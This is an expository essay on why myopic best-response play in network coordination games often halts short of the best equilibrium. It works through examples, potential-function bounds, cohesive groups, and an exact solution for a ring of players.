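# Why best-response play in network coordination games stops short of the best equilibrium

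## The game, the revision rule and the best equilibrium

In a coordination game, each player does best by doing what enough of the others do. Drivers want to drive on the same side of the road as everyone else, and a messaging service is worth more to a user when more of her friends are on it. Economists also use coordination games to model the spread of new technology, bank runs and economic slumps. These games usually have several stable outcomes, some much better for the players than others. For example, an industry can stay with an old standard even though every firm would gladly switch if the others did too.

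In most of these cases a person responds to a few others, such as friends, suppliers or colleagues, and hardly at all to the rest of the population. A model can represent this by placing the players on a network. Suppose that they start with random actions and that each player, when her turn comes, switches to whichever action gives her a higher payoff at that moment. Play often fails to reach the outcome that is best for everyone. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) uses methods from statistical physics and finds that play ends instead in outcomes where actions have barely more support among neighbours than they need.

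### Players, neighbours and the threshold rule

A network is a set of players and the links between some pairs of them. Two players who share a link are neighbours, and a player's degree, k, is the number of neighbours she has. For example, six players form two triangles, a1-a2-a3 and b1-b2-b3, joined by a link between a3 and b3. Players a3 and b3 have degree 3, and the other four have degree 2.

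Each player picks one of two actions, 1 or 0, and plays it towards all her neighbours at once. A full list of who plays what is a profile, and the fraction of players on action 1 is the coordination level, ρ. In Dall'Asta's model player i receives

uᵢ = θᵢkᵢ(1 − xᵢ) + xᵢ Σ xⱼ

where xᵢ is her own action, the sum runs over her neighbours' actions, and θᵢ is a number that belongs to her, usually between 0 and 1. The formula is easier to read one action at a time. If she plays 0, the second term vanishes and she gets θᵢkᵢ whatever her neighbours do, so 0 is the safe action. If she plays 1, the first term vanishes and her payoff is simply the number of neighbours who also play 1. Call that number m. Action 1 then pays at least as well as action 0 exactly when m ≥ θᵢkᵢ or, after division by her degree, when the share of her neighbours on 1 is at least θᵢ. That is why θᵢ is her threshold.

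Let all six players in the triangles have θ = 0.4. The safe action gives a payoff of 0.8 to a player of degree 2 and 1.2 to a3 and b3. So a1, a2, b1 and b2 each need at least one neighbour playing 1 to prefer 1, while a3 and b3 need at least two.

A player's best response is the action with the highest payoff against her neighbours' current actions. When both actions have the same payoff, the model needs a tie rule. In Dall'Asta's model the player chooses 1, whereas in the simulations in Tomassini and Pestelacci's *Evolution of Coordination in Social Networks* (2010) she keeps her current action. The choice of rule hardly matters if thresholds are drawn at random from a continuous range, because exact ties then have probability zero. It can matter a good deal when the numbers are round, as for a player with a threshold of one half and four neighbours. No tie can occur in the triangles.

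Under best-response dynamics, players revise one at a time in random order, each choosing her best response to her neighbours' current actions. Tomassini and Pestelacci call the rule myopic because players consider only the immediate payoff. A player needs to know only her own payoffs, who her neighbours are and what they are doing. Play halts at a Nash equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no player can gain by switching alone. Play always halts in this game because every switch that raises the switching player's payoff also raises the potential, a single function of the whole profile, by the same amount.

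A Nash equilibrium rules out gains only for a player who switches alone, so two neighbours may still both gain by switching together. With thresholds above 0 and no higher than 1, everybody playing 0 is an equilibrium on any network, and so is everybody playing 1, even if the second is much better.

Whether there are equilibria between these extremes depends on the shape of the network. If every player is a neighbour of every other and all have the same threshold, there are none. A player on 0 then has one more neighbour on 1 than a player on 1 does, because a player does not count herself. So if the players on 1 have enough neighbours on 1 to stay, the players on 0 have enough to switch. Missing links make it possible for some players to stay on 1 while others stay on 0. The triangles have exactly four equilibria in pure actions: all 0, all 1, and the two profiles in which one triangle plays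 1 and the other plays 0. Members of the same triangle always play the same action in equilibrium. If two of them play 1, the third has the two neighbours on 1 that she needs to join them. If only one plays 1, she switches to 0, since a1 would have no neighbour on 1 and a3 would have at most one, b3. When one triangle plays 1 and the other plays 0, the second stays on 0 because even b3 has only one neighbour on 1, a3.

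### The stag hunt, payoff dominance and risk dominance

With two players and one link, the model reduces to the stag hunt, a story game theorists take from Rousseau. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag requires both hunters, while either can catch a hare alone, but a hare is worth less. In the notation above, each hunter gets 1 if both hunt the stag, 0 if he hunts it alone, and θ if he hunts a hare, regardless of what the other does.

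Dall'Asta gets the network payoff by letting each player play a two-player game of this kind with every neighbour, using the same action throughout, and adding up the results. He begins with general payoffs: a if both choose 1, d if both choose 0, b for a player who chooses 1 against 0, and c for one who chooses 0 against 1. With a > c and d > b, the threshold works out as

θ = (d − b) / (a − c + d − b)

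and setting a = 1, b = 0 and c = d = θ gives the formula for uᵢ.

Two standard criteria give reasons to expect one equilibrium of the stag hunt over the other. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that gives every player more, which is the stag for any θ below 1. Risk dominance, introduced by John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, favours the action that is safer when a player is unsure what the other will do. If a hunter thinks her partner is equally likely to go for the stag or the hare, the stag yields 1/2 on average and the hare yields θ, so action 1 is risk-dominant when θ is below 1/2 and action 0 when θ is above it. Risk dominance has no single agreed extension to many players, but the obvious one gives the same threshold. If half of a player's k neighbours choose each action, she prefers 1 when k/2 > θk, or θ < 1/2.

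In the two triangles with θ = 0.4, action 1 is therefore better on both payoff and risk. If everyone still ends up playing 0, the cause cannot be that action 1 was riskier in this sense.

### Why the equilibrium with the most players on 1 is best

One equilibrium lies above another if everyone who plays 1 in the lower one also plays 1 in the higher one. Nobody is worse off in the higher equilibrium. A player who plays 0 in both gets θᵢkᵢ in both. A player who plays 1 in both gets the number of her neighbours who play 1, which cannot be smaller in the higher equilibrium. A player who plays 0 in the lower equilibrium and 1 in the higher gets θᵢkᵢ in the lower. She gets at least as much in the higher, because she is playing a best response and could still get θᵢkᵢ by playing 0.

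The argument does not depend on the details of the payoff. In *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities*, Milgrom and Roberts (1990) proved a general version for games in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the rest. If, in addition, no player's payoff falls when the others raise their actions, one equilibrium is best for everybody and one is worst for everybody. In their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, Vives and Vravosinos (2024) call the extra condition positive spillovers and identify the best equilibrium as the largest and the worst as the smallest.

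The game has a largest equilibrium, called the maximal equilibrium. Suppose everybody starts on 1, and players with too few neighbours on 1 drop to 0, one after another, until nobody else wants to. The number of players on 1 only falls, so no one who has dropped ever wants to return. The players who are on 1 in any given equilibrium never drop, because they have enough neighbours on 1 among themselves. The end point is therefore an equilibrium that lies above every other. The same procedure run upwards from all 0 gives the minimal equilibrium.

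The maximal equilibrium is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other profile, equilibrium or not, makes somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Suppose a rival profile gave every player at least as much as the maximal equilibrium does. Each player gets at least θᵢkᵢ in the maximal equilibrium, since she could always have played 0. A player on 1 gets a payoff equal to her number of neighbours on 1, so each player on 1 in the rival profile must have at least θᵢkᵢ such neighbours. None of these players would drop in the descent from all 1, so they are all on 1 in the maximal equilibrium too, with at least as many neighbours on 1 as in the rival profile. The players on 0 in the rival profile get only θᵢkᵢ, so nobody does better there than in the maximal equilibrium. When no threshold exceeds 1, the result is immediate, because the maximal equilibrium is all 1 and gives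 every player her full degree, the most that the formula allows.

Dall'Asta writes, as do Vives and Vravosinos, that equilibria in such games can be Pareto-ranked. This is true when one equilibrium lies above the other, but not of every pair. For example, "only the a-triangle on 1" and "only the b-triangle on 1" cannot be ranked, because a1 gets 2 in the first and 0.8 in the second, while b1 gets 0.8 in the first and 2 in the second.

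The other concerns the step from general payoffs to the formula. Dall'Asta describes setting c = d = θ as a choice without loss of generality, which is right for best responses, because they depend only on the threshold, but not quite right for welfare. Suppose two neighbours get 3 each if both play 1, 2 each if both play 0, and nothing if they differ. The threshold is again 2/5, so the best responses in the triangles don't change. But b3 now gets 6 when everyone plays 0 and only 4 when the a-triangle plays 1, because she no longer matches a3. The intermediate equilibrium is therefore no longer better for everybody than all 0, and a rise in ρ short of full coordination need not benefit every player. All 1 is still the best for every player, which is the comparison that matters most here.

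### One start, three endings

Now suppose a1 and b1 begin on action 1 and the other four on 0, with the original payoffs. Four players want to change. Players a1 and b1 have no neighbour on 1, so they get nothing and would each gain 0.8 by switching to 0. Players a2 and b2 each have one neighbour on 1 and would gain 0.2 by switching to 1. Players a3 and b3 also have one neighbour each on 1, but they need two, so they stay on 0.

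The order in which players revise is the only thing that differs between the following histories. If a1 revises first and b1 second, both switch to 0 and play stops with everyone on 0. If a2 revises first, she switches to 1, which gives a1 a reason to stay on 1 and means both of a3's neighbours are on 1. Suppose a3 then switches to 1 and b1 revises next. No one else in b1's triangle is on 1, so she switches to 0, and play stops with one triangle on 1. If a2 and b2 revise first, both switch to 1, a3 and b3 follow, and everyone ends on 1.

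| Where play halts | One order of switches that leads there | ρ | Total payoff | Marginal players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | a1, b1 | 0 | 5.6 | a1, a2, b1, b2 |
| The a-triangle on 1 | a2, a3, b1 | 1/2 | 8.8 | a3, b1, b2, b3 |
| All 1 | a2, b2, a3, b3 | 1 | 14 | none |

If every player is equally likely to be the next to revise, the first change is a drop by a1 or b1 half the time. That player's triangle then stays on 0 permanently, and the other ends on 0 or 1 with equal probability. The other half of the time, a2 or b2 (say a2) joins first. Three players now want to move: a3 and b2 want to join, and b1 wants to drop. If b1 moves first, one triangle ends on 1. If b2 moves first, everybody ends on 1. If a3 moves first, b3 sees both a3 and b1 on 1 and also wants to join, so two of the three possible next moves lead to all 1. Overall, play ends at all 0 with probability 1/4, with just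 one triangle on 1 with probability 17/36, and at all 1 with probability 5/18. Play therefore misses the best equilibrium almost three times in four, even though it could be reached from the start.

The middle outcome shows why best-response play cannot correct this. Players b1 and b2 get 0.8 each. If they switched to action 1 together, they would each get 1 immediately and 2 once b3 also switched. But whichever of them switched first would get 0 until the other followed, so a player who considers only her present payoff will not switch first.

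The last column of the table requires two more definitions. A player's support is the number of neighbours who play the same action as she does, and a player is marginal if a single neighbour's switch would change her best response. In the middle outcome all six players have a support of 2, but some need more support than others. Players a1 and a2 need only one neighbour on 1 and have two, so each could lose one without switching. Player a3 needs two and has exactly two. Players b1 and b2 stay on 0 only if both of their neighbours do, while b3 stays on 0 with at most one neighbour on 1 and already has one, a3. So four of the six players are marginal, namely a3, b1, b2 and b3.

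At all 1 no player is marginal, since each has one more neighbour on 1 than she needs. At all 0 every player has as many agreeing neighbours as possible, yet the four players of degree 2 are marginal, because a single neighbour on 1 would be enough to make any of them switch. How firmly an equilibrium holds therefore depends on how many agreeing neighbours players have relative to how many they need, so the raw count is a poor guide.

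### Dall'Asta's claim and its three parts

Dall'Asta considered much larger populations, mainly on random networks. These include random regular graphs, in which every player has the same number of neighbours, chosen at random. The thresholds follow a normal distribution, and a player whose threshold is above 1, or at 0 or below, sticks to one action regardless of her neighbours. Players revise one at a time in random order. For the claim at issue, they start by choosing between the two actions at random with equal odds, so ρ starts at 0.5.

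In Appendix I of his paper, he calls best response an individually greedy process, in which a player changes her action only when the change strictly benefits her. He finds it unsurprising that play from a random start rapidly gets stuck in an equilibrium far from the best one. He describes the equilibria it reaches as generally very "superficial", meaning that actions are "on average supported by a minimal number of neighbours playing accordingly". He offers this as an intuition, without proof, to motivate the marginal equilibrium, a formal model that approximates these equilibria. In the body of the paper, he calls the same idea a hypothesis. The two-triangle example shows that play can get stuck far from the best equilibrium. But it has only six players, one threshold and a third of the players on 1 at the start, so it doesn't show how often this happens on a large network from an even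 start.

The passage contains three claims, and some can be true when others are false. One is that play stops early, meaning that few switches occur before no player wants to move. In the triangles, it takes two switches to end at all 0, three to end with one triangle on 1, and four to end at all 1, and no player switches twice. Play can also stop early and still reach the optimum, since a population that starts with nearly everyone on 1 may need only a few switches to get there.

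Another is that play stops far from the optimum. The natural measures of this distance are the gap in ρ between the equilibrium reached and the maximal one, and the loss of payoff. When all players have the same threshold θ, the worst case is all 0, where the payoff is θ times the payoff at all 1. In the triangles, that is 5.6 out of 14.

The remaining claim, that play stops where support is thin, is the distinctive one, and it does not follow from the others. Suppose everybody in a network has ten neighbours and a threshold of 0.4. At all 0, a player would not move until four of her neighbours had, so nobody is marginal, yet the players get only 40 per cent of what they could. That equilibrium is poor but not at all superficial. Now suppose everybody has four neighbours and a threshold of 0.9. A player on 1 needs all four neighbours on 1, so at all 1 every player is marginal, although no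 outcome is better. Measuring ρ alone can therefore show how far from the optimum play has stopped, but not how much support the players have there.

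## What can be proved about where best response stops

Some results about best-response play hold on every network, for any starting profile and order of moves. They bound how long play can last and how low payoffs can be where it stops. They also show which groups of players can keep to one action while everyone around them plays the other.

### The potential

Dall'Asta uses the potential

V = L − Σ θᵢkᵢxᵢ

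where L is the number of links with both ends on 1. The sum adds up, over the players on 1, the safe payoffs they give up. Suppose player i has m neighbours on 1 and switches from 0 to 1. L rises by m and the sum rises by θᵢkᵢ, so V changes by m − θᵢkᵢ. Her own payoff goes from θᵢkᵢ to m, which is the same change. A switch from 1 to 0 reverses both.

No player switches at a loss, so V never falls during best-response play. A profile is an equilibrium exactly when no single switch would raise V, which makes it a local maximum of V. V may be much higher at other profiles, but players who move one at a time and never accept a loss cannot follow a path that first lowers V.

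V also differs from total payoff. A new link between two players on 1 is worth 1 to each of them, so it adds 2 to the total, while V counts it once. If U is the total payoff, then

U = V + L + Σ θᵢkᵢ

where the sum now runs over all players and never changes. When a player switches to 1, the rise in L is exactly what her neighbours gain, and she ignores it. Ferraioli, Goldberg and Ventre (2013), in *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games*, found the same mismatch in a related game. Each of their players has a private belief and bears a cost for expressing an opinion that differs from it or from a neighbour's opinion. The potential counts each disagreement between neighbours once, and the total cost counts it twice.

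### How long play can last

A rising potential proves that play ends, but it gives no useful limit on the number of switches, because a single rise can be tiny. A player with a threshold of 0.4999 and four neighbours, two of them on 1, gains only 0.0004 by switching to 1. The size of the gain doesn't affect her choice, though. She plays 1 when at least two neighbours do, as she would with any threshold above 1/4 and no higher than 1/2.

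So let τᵢ be θᵢkᵢ rounded up to a whole number, which is the number of neighbours on 1 that player i needs to play 1, and replace θᵢkᵢ with τᵢ − 1/2 in the potential. Best responses stay the same, since a whole number m is at least τᵢ exactly when it is greater than τᵢ − 1/2. Every switch now raises the potential by at least 1/2, because the increase is the difference between a whole number and a whole number plus one half.

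Let E be the number of links in the network, and suppose all thresholds are above 0 and no higher than 1. The adjusted potential is at most E, because L is at most E. It is also at least −E. Since τᵢ is at most kᵢ, the sum subtracted from L is at most the total degree of the players on 1. That total counts each link between two of them twice, so L minus the total equals the negative of the number of links that touch a player on 1. The potential can therefore rise by at most 2E, and play stops after at most 4E switches. If some players are stubborn, with thresholds outside this range, the limit is 4E + 2n for n players.

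A random regular graph in which each of n players has K neighbours has E = nK/2 edges, so the limit of 4E switches is an average of 2K per player, however large the population. With four neighbours each, the limit is eight switches per player on average. This doesn't count turns on which a player has no wish to switch. If each turn goes to a player picked at random, the chance of picking one who wants to switch is at least 1/n until play ends, so the expected number of turns is at most 4En.

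Ferraioli and colleagues had used the same device in their opinion game, where they replaced each belief with an equivalent one from the list 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 1. The limit is lower still under majority rule, where a player switches only if more than half of her neighbours disagree with her. Bredereck, Jacobs and Kellerhals show in *Maximizing the Spread of an Opinion in Few Steps* that play then stops after at most E switches. With two opinions, this is because each switch reduces the number of disagreeing links by at least one. They also report that some networks and orders of play need a number of switches proportional to n², which is consistent with the limit because a dense network has about that many links.

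Slow convergence therefore cannot explain why play stops short of the best equilibrium. The limit on switches does not force play to stop short either, because going from an even start to all 1 takes only about n/2 switches if no player switches away from 1.

The argument assumes that players move one at a time. If two neighbours start on different actions and both revise at once, each copies the other and they swap actions for ever. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012) proved in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* that simultaneous best response always ends either in an equilibrium or in a cycle of two alternating profiles, within a number of steps proportional to n².

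It also assumes that all links count equally. Ferraioli and colleagues built a network with unequal positive weights on which best response can take exponentially long. The network is a chain of six-player modules whose link weights shrink by more than a factor of eight from each module to the next. During one long cycle in a module, one of its players switches four times, which sets off two long cycles in the next module. With n modules, the last one goes through 2ⁿ⁻¹ long cycles. This slow run requires an adversary to choose who moves at each step, and Ferraioli and colleagues left open whether a random order can be as slow.

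*Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games* (Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta, 2018) studies games in which each link has its own payoff table, which may reward neighbours for acting differently. Finding even one equilibrium in pure actions is then as hard as the hardest local search problems, though small random changes to the payoffs make very long play unlikely. The game with equal links avoids this difficulty, because best response starting from all 1 reaches an equilibrium in at most n switches.

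### Stuck on a local maximum, or drawn to the wrong one

When all players have the same threshold, the potential takes a form that shows what is at stake. Let D be the total degree of the players on 1, and B the number of mixed links, which join a player on 1 to a player on 0. D counts every link between two players on 1 twice and every mixed link once, so L = (D − B)/2 and

V = (1/2 − θ)D − B/2

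At all 1 there are no mixed links and D is 2E, so V = E(1 − 2θ). At all 0, V is 0.

If θ is below 1/2, no profile has a higher potential than all 1, since D cannot exceed 2E and B cannot be negative. The best equilibrium is then also the profile with the highest potential, so any play that misses it has stopped at a local maximum. Mixed links create these local maxima. A cluster of players on 0 may gain from moving to 1 together, but the first to move creates mixed links before the others can remove them. In the two triangles with θ = 0.4, V is 0.2 when one triangle plays 1 and 1.4 when both do, but a dip of only 0.2 keeps play at the lower value.

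If θ is above 1/2, every profile except all 0 has a negative potential. When θ = 0.6, for example, the total payoff is 2E at all 1 and 1.2E at all 0, so everybody still prefers all 1, but V is −0.2E at all 1. A method that always found the highest V would therefore settle on the worst equilibrium. Escaping from local maxima is a remedy only when θ is below 1/2. The same restriction applies to stochastic stability, which under the usual model of mistakes selects the profile with the highest potential.

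When thresholds differ across players on a regular network, all 1 likewise has a higher potential than all 0 if the average threshold is below 1/2. However, a profile in which some players choose 1 and others choose 0 may have a higher potential than either.

### Groups that can hold their action

The potential shows that play can get stuck, but not which players are stuck. Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, gives a condition under which a group stays stuck. He calls a group p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of her neighbours inside the group. If all members of a θ-cohesive group play 1, none of them switches to 0, whatever outsiders do and in whatever order players move. The first to switch would have to prefer 0 while all the other members still played 1, but her neighbours in the group already give her the share θ she needs to stay on 1.

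A group on 0 holds in the same way if every member has more than a share 1 − θ of her neighbours inside it, since the outsiders then make up less than θ. (If indifferent players stay put instead of choosing 1, a share of exactly 1 − θ is enough.)

A group's cohesion is the smallest share of neighbours that any member has inside the group, so a larger group is not necessarily more cohesive. When players stand in a line and each has two neighbours, a block of a million consecutive players is only 1/2-cohesive, because the player at each end has one neighbour outside the block.

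A profile is an equilibrium exactly when the players on 1 are cohesive enough to stay on 1 and the players on 0 are cohesive enough to stay on 0. If everybody has K neighbours and needs at least τ of them on 1 to choose 1, each player on 1 must have at least τ neighbours on 1, and each player on 0 must have at least K − τ + 1 neighbours on 0. With K = 4 and θ = 0.4, τ is 2, so the two minimums are 2 and 3.

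Equilibrium requires each player to have a minimum level of support but sets no maximum. A player with exactly the minimum is marginal. If she switched away from her best response, the adjusted potential would fall by only 1/2. For other players, the fall would be larger by 1 for each supporter beyond the minimum. A superficial equilibrium is therefore a local maximum from which the potential drops very little in most directions.

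### Why the starting profile and the order of moves matter

A player's advantage from choosing action 1 over action 0 is m − θᵢkᵢ, which grows as more of her neighbours move to 1. Economists call this property increasing differences, and they call games that have it supermodular.

It follows that the equilibria form a lattice, meaning that any two of them have a lowest equilibrium above both and a highest one below both. To find the one above, we assign 1 to everyone who plays 1 in either equilibrium and 0 to everyone else. Nobody on 1 wants to switch, because each still has all the neighbours on 1 that she had before. We then let players on 0 switch to 1 until no more want to. Any equilibrium above the original two must also have these players on 1, so the result is the lowest. To find the one below, we assign 1 only to those who play 1 in both equilibria, then let players switch to 0 until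 no more want to.

Increasing differences also explain why the descent from all 1 always ends at the maximal equilibrium and the climb from all 0 at the minimal one. Drops can only lead to further drops, and joins to further joins, so the order of moves doesn't affect where either process ends. From a random start, some players want to join while others want to drop, and the order in which they move can change the outcome, as it did in the two triangles.

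Bredereck and Elkind's *Manipulating Opinion Diffusion in Social Networks* gives an order of play that reaches the largest equilibrium reachable from the starting profile in at most 2n switches. The paper proves this for majority rule, but the argument carries over to other thresholds. Players who want to switch to 1 do so first, until nobody else wants to. Then players who want to switch to 0 do so, again until nobody else wants to. No other order can bring a player to 1 who is not already there at the end of the first phase. The players on 1 in any reachable equilibrium are therefore all on 1 after the first phase, and they support one another well enough to stay there through the second. Reversing the two phases leads to the smallest reachable equilibrium.

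Feldman, Snappir and Tamir (2020), in *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics*, propose a measure of how much the order of moves matters. For a given rule for choosing who moves next, they compare the worst equilibrium the rule can reach with the best one reachable from the same start, in the least favourable case. They apply the measure to games of network building and job scheduling. In the coordination game, letting joiners go first gets a perfect score because the largest reachable equilibrium is also the best for everyone. But this requires someone to control the order, which no one does under best-response dynamics.

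The same one-way processes can find equilibria between the extremes. Echenique (2007), in *Finding all equilibria in games of strategic complements*, gave an algorithm that finds every equilibrium in pure actions. It starts at the minimal equilibrium, forces one player up to 1, and lets the others respond until no one else wants to switch. The result is a candidate, which is an equilibrium only if the forced player would choose to stay on 1. The algorithm does this for each player on 0, then repeats the process from each candidate.

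A large network can have far too many equilibria to list. Adam and colleagues show that a ring of n players can have as few as 2 equilibria or as many as 2ⁿᐟ³ or more, depending on the thresholds. They also prove that counting the equilibria on a general network is #P-complete. Deciding whether simultaneous play can ever produce a given profile is NP-complete. No efficient general method is known for either problem.

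### How low payoffs can go

With a common threshold, everyone playing 0 yields a fraction θ of the best total payoff. No equilibrium yields less, because player i can always get θkᵢ by playing 0 and can never get more than kᵢ. When thresholds differ, the same holds with θ replaced by the average threshold, weighted by degree.

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the best total payoff to the total payoff in the worst equilibrium, and here it is 1/θ on every network. Davis, Goldman and colleagues (2011), in *Equilibria and Efficiency Loss in Games on Networks*, calculated it for a related class of games, in which neighbours who both choose action i get vᵢ each and neighbours who choose differently get nothing. In equilibrium, a player's payoff is at least vᵢ times the number of her neighbours on action i, for every i. Dividing by vᵢ and summing over the actions shows that her payoff times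 the sum of the 1/vᵢ is at least her degree. She can never get more than the highest vᵢ times her degree, so the price of anarchy is at most the highest vᵢ times that sum, and it equals this bound on some networks.

Payoffs of 1 − θ for matching on 1 and θ for matching on 0 produce the same best responses as Dall'Asta's formula. For θ up to 1/2 the bound is again 1/θ, but the worst equilibrium is different. With θ = 0.4, players still get two thirds of the best total when everyone plays 0. The worst case arises on a network with two equal sides, where each player is a neighbour of everyone on the other side and 40 per cent of each side plays 1. Each player is then indifferent between the actions and gets 0.24 per neighbour, against 0.6 when everyone plays 1. This is an equilibrium only if indifferent players keep their current actions. So when the safe action's payoff also depends on matching,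 the lowest payoffs can occur where players have just enough matching neighbours to keep their actions, whereas in the game with a fixed safe payoff they occur when everyone plays 0.

Ratios such as the price of anarchy depend heavily on how a model measures payoffs. Ferraioli and colleagues found that the price of anarchy in their opinion game has no upper limit. If everybody on a complete network privately believes 0, agreement on 0 has zero cost, but agreement on 1 is also an equilibrium and has a positive cost.

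The bound also shows how much worse a local maximum of the potential can be than the highest one. The equilibrium with the highest potential is all 1 when θ is below 1/2 and all 0 when θ is above it, so it always yields at least half of the best total. Play that stops at a lower local maximum can yield less than half. For example, when θ = 0.1 it could stop at all 0, which yields a tenth of the best total.

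### What follows for a random start

The worst case may be unlikely. For some thresholds and networks, though, we can use cohesive groups alone to work out what happens from a random start with even odds on each action.

In a large connected network where every player has K neighbours and the same threshold θ, one neighbour on 1 is enough to make a player choose 1 if θ is below 1/K. Two neighbours who both start on 1 therefore stay there, their other neighbours join them, and action 1 spreads to the whole network. A large random start almost certainly contains such a pair, so best response reaches the best equilibrium. If θ is above 1 − 1/K, a player chooses 1 only if all her neighbours do, so any two neighbours who both start on 0 spread 0 to everyone in the same way.

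In both cases, everybody ends with K supporters and needs only one. The high-threshold case is a clear exception to the idea that play stops where support is thin, because it ends at the worst equilibrium, which is very firmly supported. If the idea holds anywhere, it must be at thresholds in between.

At those thresholds, the outcome can depend on the shape of the network. Morris describes a population divided into regions along a line, where each player is a neighbour of everyone in her own region and of one player in each adjacent region. With three players per region, everybody has four neighbours. If θ lies between 1/4 and 1/2, a player needs at least two neighbours on 1 to choose 1. Each member of a pair of adjacent regions has three of her four neighbours inside the pair, so if all six players start on 0, they stay there. From an even start, a given pair starts entirely on 0 with probability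 1/64. Among 6,000 players there are 1,000 separate pairs, and the chance that none of them starts entirely on 0 is less than one in a million. A single region that starts entirely on 1 also stays there, and on average one region in eight starts that way. Play therefore almost certainly ends with both actions in use, although action 1 is better on both payoff and risk. Where a pair on 0 ends up with players on 1 on both sides, each of its members has exactly the three neighbours on 0 that she needs to stay on 0, which fits the idea of a superficial equilibrium.

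Suppose the players are instead on a large square grid, again with four neighbours each and the same range of thresholds. Morris shows that action 1 cannot spread from a finite group across an infinite grid if θ is above 1/4. But he cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi which suggests that from a random start it takes over whenever θ is below 1/2, even if few players begin on 1. On the line of regions, best response almost certainly fails from the same kind of start. The grid differs because no finite group of players on 0 can sustain itself there. A player on 0 needs three neighbours on 0 to stay, and a player at the corner of an island of 0s has at most two, so the island shrinks from its corners. A square block of four players on 1 stays on 1, and a growing area of 1s can use such blocks to start each new row.

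Random regular graphs, which Dall'Asta studies, fit neither pattern. For thresholds between 1/K and 1 − 1/K, a group can hold either action only if each member has at least two neighbours inside it, and any finite group like this contains a closed loop of links. Large random regular graphs have very few short loops, and their number does not grow with the population, so small groups like the pairs of regions are too rare to hold back more than a negligible share of the players. Any groups that keep a substantial share of the population on 0 must be large, and they must form during play, as players join and drop in random order. The potential, the lattice and the payoff bound apply to the resulting equilibrium, but they do not determine how many players are on 1 or how much support those players have.

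## An exact solution for players on a ring

On a ring, where every player has one neighbour on each side, we can calculate exactly where play stops and how much support the players have there. Suppose the ring is long, θ = 1/2, and each player starts on 1 or 0 with equal probability. Indifferent players keep their current action.

The safe action then gives a payoff of 1, and action 1 gives 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many neighbours play it. A player whose neighbours play different actions gets 1 either way, so she does not switch. A player switches only when both neighbours play the other action, and she then gains 1.

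With θ = 1/2, the potential is V = −B/2, where B is the number of mixed links. All 1 and all 0 have no mixed links, so they share the highest potential, and neither action is risk-dominant. Every player's payoff is still twice as high in all 1 as in all 0.

### Why a switch works like a landing molecule

If seven players in a row play 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, the third and fourth each disagree with both neighbours. If the third switches, the row becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the fourth no longer wants to switch because one neighbour now agrees with her. If the fourth switches instead, the row becomes 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the third stays. Either way, two adjacent mixed links disappear and one remains.

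After a switch, three players in a row play the same action. Each has a neighbour among the three who agrees with her, so none of them switches again. Therefore no player switches twice, and two neighbours who start on the same action never switch. Play stops when every player agrees with at least one neighbour.

Chemists call the same process random sequential adsorption. Molecules land one at a time at random places on a surface, stick where they land, and block the places they cover. Each link of the ring corresponds to a site, which is empty if the link is mixed and occupied if its two players agree. A switch fills two adjacent empty sites, as a dimer (a molecule made of two units) does when it lands.

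*Jamming and metastability in one dimension* (Krapivsky and Luck, 2022) traces the solution to the chemist Paul Flory, who found that dimers landing on an empty line eventually cover 1 − 1/e², or 86.5 per cent, of it. An empty line corresponds to players whose starting choices alternate between 1 and 0 around the ring. With a random start, half the sites are already occupied.

Krapivsky and Luck also explain why such problems have exact solutions. Once a dimer has landed, events on one side of it cannot affect the other, a property they call shielding. On the ring, players who can no longer move provide this shielding.

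### The calculation

Measure time so that each player gets one turn per unit of time on average, and let Cₗ be the chance that l given links in a row are all mixed. In a random profile each link is mixed with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so Cₗ starts at (1/2)ˡ. (The number of mixed links on a ring must be even, but this makes no difference when the ring is long.)

No switch ever creates a mixed link, so Cₗ can only fall. Inside a row of l mixed links there are l − 1 players who disagree with both neighbours, and any of them will break the row when her turn comes. The player at either end of the row will break it only if the next link along is mixed as well, and the chance of l + 1 mixed links in a row is Cₗ₊₁. Adding up these cases gives

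dCₗ/dt = −(l − 1)Cₗ − 2Cₗ₊₁

Now try a solution of the form Cₗ = Azˡ, where A and z change over time but do not depend on l. The terms proportional to l require dz/dt = −z, so z = exp(−t)/2. The remaining terms require dA/dt = (1 − 2z)A, so A = exp(t + exp(−t) − 1). For a single link, this means

C₁ = (1/2) exp(exp(−t) − 1)

The share of mixed links starts at 1/2 and falls towards 1/(2e), or 18.4 per cent. C₂ falls to zero, as it must if no two mixed links are adjacent at the end.

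De Smedt, Godrèche and Luck (2002), in *Jamming, freezing and metastability in one-dimensional spin systems*, reach the same answer for a chain of magnetic spins, each of which points up or down and flips only if that lowers the energy. Each mixed link adds 1 to the energy, and each link in agreement subtracts 1. They find a final energy of −1 + 1/e per spin, which means that a share 1/(2e) of the links is mixed.

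Players soon stop switching. About three quarters of the fall in mixed links happens by the time players have had an average of one turn each. De Smedt and colleagues show that the time of the last switch grows only as the logarithm of the number of players. By their formula, the last switch comes after about five turns per player on a ring of 1,000 and about twelve on a ring of a million.

Only players who disagree with both neighbours at the start can ever switch, and they make up a quarter of the population. Of these, 63 per cent switch. The others do not, because a neighbour switches to match them before they act. A ring of 1,000 players therefore stops changing after about 158 switches, whereas getting every player to 1 would take about 500.

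### Support and payoffs where play stops

The ring settles into alternating blocks of 1s and 0s, with an average length of 2e, or 5.4 players. Every block has at least two members, so no player has more than one mixed link. Since each mixed link joins two players, 1/e of the players, or 36.8 per cent, have one agreeing neighbour, and the other 63.2 per cent have two. Players with one agreeing neighbour are marginal, since each would switch if that neighbour did.

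The mean payoff follows from the same result, though De Smedt and colleagues do not calculate it because their model uses energies instead of payoffs. By symmetry, half the players end on 1. A player on 0 gets 1, and a player on 1 gets 2 minus the number of mixed links she touches. Each mixed link touches one player on 1, so the mean payoff is 3/2 minus the number of mixed links per player, which is 1/(2e). This gives about 1.32, or 66 per cent of the 2 that everyone gets when all play 1. The mean payoff at the start is 1, so play achieves about a third of the possible gain.

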